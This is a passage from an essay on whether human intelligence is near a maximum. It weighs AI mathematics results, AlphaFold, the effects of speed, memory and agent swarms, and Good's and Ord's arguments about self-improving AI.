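The audit gives no figure for how long Claude took. OpenAI reported that the October results took an average of three hours of ordinary computing each. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

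Another big result took much more work. Awan (2026) reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a problem in September, and that they built on earlier human research. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents before. If a swarm of that size worked on this problem the whole time, it put in 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work.

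Human help can be very slight. In August, Anthropic (2026) described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but, drawing on decades of earlier work, raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Anthropic reported that Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the result "after some encouraging prompts". The mathematician Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the usual procedure as pasting in an open problem, adding something like "go for it!" and waiting an hour or two.

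On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

### Better ideas, or just more of them?

The five-page proof and the 250,000-page proof have different implications for claim 2. Reading the longer one at ten pages an hour would take more than 12 years of full-time work. A much shorter proof may exist, but no person could have written this one, however good their ideas were. Writing it depended on speed and memory, so it is mainly relevant to claim 3.

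The shorter proof is harder to explain under claim 2. It is only five pages long, so specialists can't have missed it because they lacked the time or memory to write it down. The axioms hadn't changed either. Nobody had found the right construction, and Enflo, one of the leading experts, had argued for the wrong answer three years earlier. This suggests that human mathematicians were far from getting everything they could out of what they already knew.

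But a short proof can still be very hard to find. The source file of Claude's paper is about 22 kilobytes, and there are around 10^53,000 possible files of that size. Claude may have tried far more ideas than people did without having better ones.

The time a machine takes to solve a problem doesn't show whether it had better ideas or just tried more of them. A mathematician who tries 50 ideas a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, would need 200 years on average to succeed. A machine that tries 1,000 equally poor ideas an hour would need an average of ten hours. So would a second machine that tries only ten ideas an hour, each with a 1 in 100 chance. We would have to count their failed attempts to tell the two machines apart.

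In the October release, OpenAI's model produced about one result for every 11 problems it was given, and one full solution for every 17. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need between two working weeks and ten months to say that much. If the failed attempts were just as long, the total per result would be roughly half a year to nine years of talking.

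That is a lot of thought, but specialists have worked longer on many famous problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for most of her career on one of the 372, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. So the number of ideas probably doesn't fully explain the results, and the model's ideas were probably better on average than those from a brute-force search. The comparison is crude, though, because people reject many ideas without putting them into words. The model's good judgement may also come from practice on a huge number of problems in training. In that case it has great skill at mathematics, but not necessarily a better conversion ratio than a person.

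Another clue is where the ideas came from. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described most of the help that AI gave with Paul Erdős's problems earlier in 2026 as "a kind of souped-up literature search", although models also combined known theorems in new ways. One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, ruling out zeros in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

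Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the release. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". A model that has read nearly everything can try Sauer's trick on every problem, while most people who work on those problems have never heard of it. This looks like an advantage in memory, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and recognising where an old trick will work is a large part of mathematical talent.

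Other proofs contain ideas that specialists did not recognise. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes first impressions of the Unique Games proof from Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof centres on "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. She suspected that a proof using a more natural code might also exist. If she is right that the code is new, the model can't have found it by reading.

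Researchers could collect better evidence without much difficulty. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results, whereas Anthropic released detailed transcripts for its August result on the Riemann hypothesis. With transcripts for many problems, including failures, researchers could count the approaches a model tried and check whether it chose better ones after each failed attempt. They could also run an older model for a hundred times as long. If it solved the same problems, speed would explain most of the progress.

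For now, claim 2 looks false for mathematics if "near the maximum" means near what the known axioms allow. It could still be true of how much people learn from each idea they try. But if Chollet means only this, a machine can far outperform people without disproving the claim. Mathematicians had used computers and databases for decades without gaining this advantage. Chollet could call Claude one of the "externalized cognitive tools", but when a person's whole contribution is to paste in a problem and write "go for it!", it is hard to see the result as an extension of that person's thinking.

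### If understanding is the measure

Many mathematicians value understanding over the number of problems solved. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted that AI can solve major open problems in many areas, but called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers will break this connection between solutions and understanding, and that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms the field.

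Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack understanding don't know which questions to ask. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the standard for understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

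If we judge intelligence by understanding, people might still be ahead of AI despite its 32 solved problems. The poor writing in the papers gives this some support. Quanta Magazine reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude "so poorly written", and Aaronson noted the day after the October release that hardly any human seemed to have understood any of its proofs. But an author can understand something and explain it badly. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the Unique Games proof was supposed to achieve, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims from throughout the paper.

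There is no agreed way to measure understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants mathematicians to give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they do for new proofs. This would reward people for making an idea clear, but it would be hard to turn into a test because readers differ in what they find clear.

Reuse of a proof would be easier to measure. Someone who understands a proof should be able to apply its idea to other problems and solve them in fewer attempts. This is close to Chollet's conversion ratio, with the proof as the experience. In May, people took only a week to adapt the technique behind OpenAI's unit distance result and disprove another major conjecture. To compare people with machines, one could show both the same new proof and count how many fewer failed attempts each then makes on a related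 problem.

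## Speed, memory and copies: protein structures and faster minds

In mathematics, it is hard to tell whether AI had better ideas than people or just tried more of them. Trying more ideas takes speed and memory, which Chollet regards as separate from intelligence and mostly available to people through tools. We need to test this third claim separately for each machine advantage. A notebook, for instance, can make up for a poor memory but can't make anyone think faster.

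In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superior mind could take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today, across many very general fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

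Even if people had reached Chollet's optimality bound, the speed and collective forms would still be possible, because neither requires a mind better than ours. Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He also thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

He bases his case for speed on hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while signals between computer parts can travel at the speed of light. If any two parts of a system have to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain can't be larger than 0.11 cubic metres, but a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

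These figures don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, because billions of neurons work at the same time and a large language model needs many billions of calculations to produce one word. A model that writes 100 words a second is still 40 times as fast as someone who speaks at 150 words a minute.

### Faster than what?

Hutter pointed out in 2012 that the effect of a speed-up depends on what else speeds up. If an agent and its surroundings speed up by the same factor, they interact as before, and the agent couldn't notice the change without an outside clock.

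If only the surroundings run faster, the effect is the same as slowing the agent down. The agent gets more information between actions but has less time to think about it. Hutter gives the example of someone whose colleagues are slow to reply. If they replied faster, that person would get more done and make better-informed decisions, until the replies came in too quickly to read.

If the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it can think longer about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions. But it also waits longer, by its own sense of time, for anything new to happen. Hutter suspected that anyone with limited information can do only so much with it, however long they think.

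In chess, where players see the whole board, having more time to think improved people's performance by about 600 rating points in games where Leela played without a rook. But a weather forecaster who thought a thousand times faster would still have the same measurements.

Hutter added that extra computation helps only if the agent's method uses it well. For simple, well-defined search and planning problems, some methods find the best answer if they run long enough. For realistic learning problems, ordinary methods usually stop improving before they find it. He concluded that it is hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count one without the other.

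### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people can take in or express only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. An expert typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

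Other skills give similar results. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits a second. A record holder at memorising a shuffled deck of cards managed 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's highest figures are for reading, at up to 45, and recognising objects, at up to 50. The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why so little of this reaches our behaviour.

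The estimate counts only information that people demonstrably use or express, so it doesn't measure the thinking in between. A grandmaster who considers a position for ten minutes and then picks one of 35 legal moves has expressed about five bits, but the brain processed far more information to choose that move.

The low rate matters for claim 3 because a person has to take in anything stored in a notebook or a database at this rate before thinking about it. A terabyte of plain English text, which fits on a cheap memory card, contains about a trillion letters. At 40 bits a second, a person would need nearly 800 years to read it without sleeping. A search engine can find the right page instantly, but only for someone who knows what to look for, so a connection between two pages that nobody has thought to compare will probably go unnoticed.

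### What a notebook can't hold

Towell calls Chollet's appeal to external tools for memory the weakest point in Chollet's argument. A notebook stores information, but working memory is what a person can consider at once. You can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but according to Towell you still have to think about how they are related "7 at a time, serially".

The seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. More recent estimates are lower. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in 2001 and concluded that people can hold about four "chunks" when they can't silently repeat or group them. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single item. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four chunks to a small child, but one to an adult who recognizes the year the Second World War ended.

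Practice can make chunks much larger. In a 1980 experiment by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised repeating lists of digits for more than 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. His general working memory evidently hadn't grown, but he had learned to fit more digits into it. Similarly, an engineer working on a complicated machine can think of a pump as one thing and ignore its parts until it breaks.

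This works less well when everything depends on everything else. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues gave people with experience in statistics a set of bar charts in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. Participants did worse with each added factor from two to four, and with five they did no better than chance. They could look at the charts the whole time, so they didn't have to remember the data. This is good evidence for Towell's point that having information on paper doesn't increase how much we can consider at once.

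But Towell goes too far when he says that patterns spread over hundreds of variables are "invisible to you, even with perfect external storage". Suppose a lamp lights up whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on. If each switch is set by a coin flip, someone who has checked 499 of them still has only a 50 percent chance of guessing whether the lamp is on. Yet anyone can work it out by checking all 500 in turn and remembering only whether the number on so far is odd or even.

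In 1936, Alan Turing based his model of a computer on a person who calculates with pencil and paper and can be in only a limited number of states of mind. With enough paper, such a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Paper can therefore make up for a small working memory, as long as the person knows the right procedure and has enough time. But a small working memory may make the procedure much harder to find, and the calculation may take too long to be practical.

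### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called residues. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the order of the residues.

In 2020, AlphaFold entered a competition in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

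Towell thinks people failed because a protein's shape depends on thousands of simultaneous interactions that can't be broken down into groups of seven. He attributes AlphaFold's success to processing the whole network of interactions together, which he considers qualitatively different from "doing what humans do, but faster".

The 2021 paper by John Jumper and colleagues describes what the program does:

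1. It searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. If two residues touch, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other, so residues that vary together are probably close in space. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins.
2. It makes a table with an entry for every pair of residues. A protein with 400 residues has 160,000 entries, and each entry consists of 128 numbers.
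3. It revises the table 48 times. In each round it exchanges information between the table and the aligned sequences, and compares pairs that form a triangle. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. It turns the table into positions for the atoms. It then feeds its results back in and repeats the process a few times.

The table for 400 residues contains about 20 million numbers, so Towell is right that AlphaFold holds far more information at once than any person could. But he is wrong that the problem can't be broken down, because a triangle involves only three residues, fewer than the four chunks a person can hold in mind. AlphaFold gets from triangles to a whole protein by keeping every intermediate result and repeatedly revising them all.

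A person with enough paper could do the same in principle. For 400 residues, there are 64 million ways to choose a first, second and third corner. At one per second, 16 hours a day, going through them once would take three years, and doing it 48 times would take nearly 150. Each comparison also requires a lot of arithmetic, so it would really take far longer. Larger working memory and greater speed are hard to separate here, because a person without the extra memory would need extra speed to make up for it.

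### Memory or data?

AlphaFold also trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, many of which had taken experimenters months or years to determine. To predict a new structure, it searches for evolutionarily related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when the search finds fewer than about 30 of these, while going beyond 100 adds little. AlphaFold therefore works quite differently from a physicist who calculates how a chain must fold from the forces between its atoms.

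Data alone can't explain AlphaFold's success. The other teams in the 2020 competition could use the same public databases, and the best of them had nearly three times AlphaFold's error. OpenFold, an open reproduction of the program, made good predictions after training on only about 10,000 protein chains. AlphaFold needed the data, but its large table, and the way it revised that table, let it get more from the data than its competitors did. In Chollet's terms, a better use of memory raised AlphaFold's conversion ratio.

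A person taking in 10 bits a second would need about 170 years of full-time work to get through the same 170,000 protein structures. A protein with 300 residues has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. If each atom has three coordinates of 10 bits each, the structure contains about 72,000 bits, which would take two hours to take in. People can learn the general principles of protein structure from far fewer examples, but those principles were not enough to predict most shapes accurately.

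Biologists can look up AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database, so Chollet is right that people have access to the benefit. But a biologist who looks up a structure gets only the result and doesn't become any better at predicting the next one, because the machine does the thinking, as with Claude's proofs. If AlphaFold still counts as a tool in Chollet's sense, then so does any machine that answers questions, however far it exceeds us, and claim 3 is true only because it uses the word "tool" so broadly.

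### Waiting for experiments

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for experiments. A machine does the same thinking faster, but the experiments take as long as before.

| Speed of thinking | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of waiting | Total weeks | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
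| 1,000 times faster | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In general, if *w* is the share of the time spent waiting and the rest runs *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the project just under 10 times faster. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed provides more than half of that overall speedup, and the next hundredfold increase less than doubles the project's speed.

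However, the machine can start other projects while it waits. With enough laboratories, it could complete 1,000 times as many projects per year as a person who also never stopped thinking, although each project would still take about ten weeks. This helps if the projects are independent, such as tests of different drugs, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The machine may also be able to shorten the wait by planning better. If it could get the same answer from half as many experiments, the project would take about five weeks and the overall speed-up would double to nearly 20, a much larger gain than further speed would bring at that point.

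Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed such limits in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He borrowed the economic idea of marginal return, which is how much one more unit of something adds to the result. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots won't help. Amodei thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence helps, and what else is in short supply once intelligence is plentiful.

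His list includes the speed of the outside world (cells and animals grow at their own pace), missing data, problems that are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits that people won't change quickly, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to hold AI back most at first. Over time, a clever enough machine could get around some of them, for instance by finding a way to do experiments in a dish that used to require a live animal.

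Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up matches the limit in the example, but his reasoning was different. He argued that a small number of major discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. His prediction is a guess, and he sells AI, but he was more cautious than people who expect a thousandfold speed-up because computers are so fast.

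Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect experiments to be the main limit. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) quotes their view that AI scientists will be limited more by physical resources and ways to test ideas than by a shortage of promising ideas. They propose a market to help allocate scarce laboratory time among experiments. Clark also describes SciUniverse, a 92-task test of how well AI can run a mostly automated laboratory. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 45.3 percent of the time, so people in many laboratories will have to do part of the work for now.

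Mathematics has almost no slow steps of this kind, which may be one reason why AI's results there came so quickly.

### One training run, a million workers

Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Once a developer has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, each with all the original's skills. No external tool lets people copy skills this way. A textbook can pass on knowledge, but each reader still has to learn it at a human pace.

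Chollet's ratio doesn't reflect the difference, because it describes one learner at a time. A model that needs 10,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job has a very low ratio, but copying can make up for that. If a million copies then do the job, the developer has used only a hundredth as much experience per worker as it would take to train a million people.

A million workers can do more ordinary work than one, but it is less clear whether they can solve harder problems, as Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to. Bostrom thinks groups do best on problems that divide into parts that members can work on and check separately. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but Hutter saw no clear sign that groups of people make more intelligent decisions as they grow.

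In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that large groups of AI agents, or swarms, will disappoint people who expect them to become superintelligent. He accepts that swarms can solve many problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up the work could change his conclusion. Smith, who published the article on his blog, called it persuasive but wasn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving so fast.

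Ord's post *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark summarises, analyses the same question. Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the four worked at the same time, the swarm could finish in about half the time. More generally, Ord found that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

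If this pattern continued, a million agents would match one agent with 729 to 15,625 times as many tokens, because a million is six tenfold increases. This pattern and Naam's view could both be right. Suppose a model needs ten times as many tokens for each additional grade of difficulty. A million agents could then solve problems only about three or four grades harder than one agent can. As with chess ratings, much of the difference comes from the choice of scale, since the same gain is enormous in tokens but modest in difficulty.

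### Why the hundredth agent adds less than the second

Some steps of a task can't start until others have finished. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates swarms of agents on such tasks, with a coordinator that sends new agents to whatever steps are ready. Extra agents can shorten the job only while there are enough ready steps for them to work on. If a task includes a chain of 20 steps that each depend on the one before and take an hour, the task will take at least 20 hours, even with a million agents.

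Agents also have to keep each other informed. If every agent talks to every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and 10,000 form nearly 50 million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Performance typically rose at first, then fell as agents repeated each other or followed conflicting lines of reasoning. On tests of logical reasoning, even the first added agents could lower performance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, dropped by about 27 percent when the number of agents rose from one to eight.

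*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled a group from 10 agents to 20. Most models completed more tasks, but nearly all became less efficient. Efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4 to 46.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents and found that the models mostly could not coordinate 50 or more.

Organising the agents better can reduce this overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), limiting which agents talk to each other keeps much of the benefit of working in parallel with less communication. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that errors spread more easily when no central agent checks the work, and that coordination adds less once a single agent is already good at the task. Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Newer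 ones may cooperate much better, but they are also better on their own, so they may gain less from cooperating.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if every copy starts from the same wrong assumption, 100 attempts may be hardly better than one. Even when one attempt succeeds, someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for a business plan.

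How much agents gain from interacting also depends on their goal. In an experiment called SwarmWorld, Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler compared agents that shared a world and its culture with agents that worked alone. They concluded that there is a "bounded form of swarm advantage" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *SwarmWorld*). Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a whole set of technologies, and less when they only had to find one record-breaking object. Some agents became explorers and others builders or maintainers, though nobody assigned these roles.

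### Ten thousand agents and one equation

The best-known success of a swarm is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The problem took OpenAI's agents 88 hours in September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the swarm had 10,000 agents.

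This seems to refute Naam, since the problem was about as hard as any in mathematics, but it is also what we would expect if swarms mainly provide speed. By Ord's figures, 10,000 agents are equivalent to one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens as each of them uses. At that rate, a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years to do what the swarm did in less than four days. To find out whether a single agent could have done it at all, OpenAI would have to run the same model alone, or with 100 agents, for much longer.

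Ord's figures also imply that the swarm used between 16 and 123 times as many tokens as the single agent would have. But nobody would let an agent work on a problem for six years, because OpenAI would have replaced the model many times by then, so the extra speed may decide whether anyone solves the problem.

### Do these advantages count as intelligence?

Chollet can reply that speed, a huge memory and a million copies make a machine better equipped than we are but not more intelligent, much as a crane lets a person lift more without making them stronger. His definition allows this reply, at least where the extra memory or computation doesn't also improve the conversion ratio. In AlphaFold's case, it did improve the ratio.

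Legg and Hutter's definition leads to a different answer, because it scores agents by what they achieve. Hutter asked whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same answers faster. The two would get the same score if there were no deadline, but the faster one would score higher in a world that keeps changing while they compute.

Which description is right affects whether people could follow a machine's reasoning. If it differed from ours only in speed, people could in principle record it and follow it in slow motion. Hutter considered this possibility for the case where humans are not far below the maximum, which he thought unlikely. Even then, an hour of thought at 1,000 times human speed would take a person 1,000 hours to follow, or about half a year of full-time work.

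By then, the machine would long since have acted on its conclusions. Suppose an attacker's AI finds a flaw in a bank's software in a minute, and the bank's engineers need a week to repair it. The customers lose the same amount of money whether we call the AI intelligent or merely fast.

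## Self-improving AI: what a ceiling would and would not prevent

A bank could eventually protect itself against an attacker's AI if the AI stayed as it was. Many people who expect superintelligence think it won't, because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. The classic argument comes from the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, or Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In numbered steps, it runs:

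1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a still better one, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

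Step 1 conflicts with claim 2 because it requires any maximum to be far above us, though it doesn't require intelligence to be unbounded. Steps 3 and 4 require room above the first machine, since a machine already at the maximum couldn't design a better one. A fairly high ceiling would still allow a few rounds of improvement, and the argument rules out a ceiling only if its "and so on" means forever. Step 5 doesn't depend on further improvement, because a machine that far surpasses everyone has left us behind before it designs anything.

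Step 3 also has a gap unrelated to ceilings. Suppose each machine is twice as good a designer as the last, but each improvement takes three times as much work as the one before. The first round takes a year, the second a year and a half, and the tenth 38 years. Progress continues, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

### Chollet's objections and two replies

Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* opens with Good's argument. At the time, Chollet thought intelligence was limited by our surroundings, not by a best possible conversion ratio.

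He argued that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and nothing else, which doesn't raise output. He expected that a superhuman AI in a human body today would achieve no more than a smart person does.

In his reply, Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience, but denied that it must need a lot. People learn Go from masters who learned from earlier masters. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and far surpassed those masters after three days of playing against itself. Learning this way works well for Go, where a computer can supply the whole environment, but less well for biology, where experiments are slow. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers, but the big ones take weeks and are expensive.

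Chollet also argued that if the brain determined what we can achieve, people with extremely high IQs would have "proportionally exceptional" success and would solve the world's major problems. Yudkowsky quoted Aaronson's answer, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", and added an argument from genetics. If a new ability required ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore common to nearly everyone, and Einstein had much the same brain as the rest of us. We can therefore infer little from the achievements of the cleverest people about what a different design could do.

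Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who discussed the essay on his blog, agreed with Chollet on this point. He thought that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and cited William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs. Such cases show that cleverness isn't enough. But IQ only ranks people, so no level of success is "proportional" to a score of 180. Chollet's later complaint about an IQ of 10,000 undermines this part of his essay.

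Chollet's argument about civilization is harder to answer. No individual could build an AI from nothing. It takes millions of people, with their books, computers and institutions, and Chollet thought that a single AI would be no more able than a single person to build something better than itself. Yudkowsky replied that one agent can sometimes beat a crowd. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four strong players.

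One chess game doesn't show that one mind could replace the semiconductor industry. A better reply is that an AI needn't work alone. If civilization does most of our thinking, a developer running a million copies of a model has something closer to a civilization than to a person. Barak argued that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than ours. Large groups of AI agents are still inefficient, as are large groups of people.

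Finally, Chollet argued that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Better robots help build better robots, and rich investors have more to invest, but fixing one bottleneck always exposes another that holds the system back. He repeated this argument in a podcast interview, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, while calling recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". As evidence, he claimed in his essay that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before.

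Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown much faster than linearly. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output rose 2.7-fold from 1900 to 1950 and nearly sevenfold from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy. Barak disagreed outright, saying that science has been accelerating because each discovery provides tools for the next.

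They were partly measuring different things. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, as with chess ratings, and there is no agreed unit for progress in physics. Chollet's bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that AI will improve overnight, but we can't infer from them how far it could eventually improve.

### Why growth can't become infinite

Ord starts with the equation that most recent models of self-improvement use. If A is the AI's ability, then

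growth in A per year = k × A^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and r determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. With r = 0, ability does not affect the pace. With r = 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles the pace, which gives exponential growth. With r = 2, doubling it quadruples the pace. In the table, ability starts at 1 and k is 1.

| Years | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
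| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | infinite |

For any r above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers use the equation because it may fit some of the growth before that date.

He also found that the infinity depends on the unrealistic assumption that every improvement helps immediately. In reality, an AI has to design its successor, and someone has to train that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose it is one year, and each generation adds the square of its current ability, as in the last column. Over five years, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is extremely fast, but after one year the AI has reached only 2, where the equation gave infinity. Ability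 stays finite because each gain is finite and only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff, the inventor of the induction method, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would run on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, and the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

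Ord proves that infinite growth requires both infinitely many generations in a finite time and gains that add up to more than any limit. Claim 1 rules out such gains if it holds for whatever A measures. A minimum generation time rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time, even if intelligence has no maximum.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds but would soon run out of such improvements. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades.

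Growth can still be fast when generations have a minimum length. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no generation can take less than a week. The first seven generations take just under four years, and after that there are 52 a year. If each of those improves ability by only 10 percent, ability grows 142-fold in the next year. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

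### Where it would stop

Ord lists several ceilings that self-improvement could run into:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The best algorithms on the best hardware still need matter and energy, and our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
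- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best program for the same computer.
- **Data.** Much of what people know isn't written down, so an AI may have no way to train certain skills.

Progress could also stall before any of these because of some weakness in the AI that starts the process.

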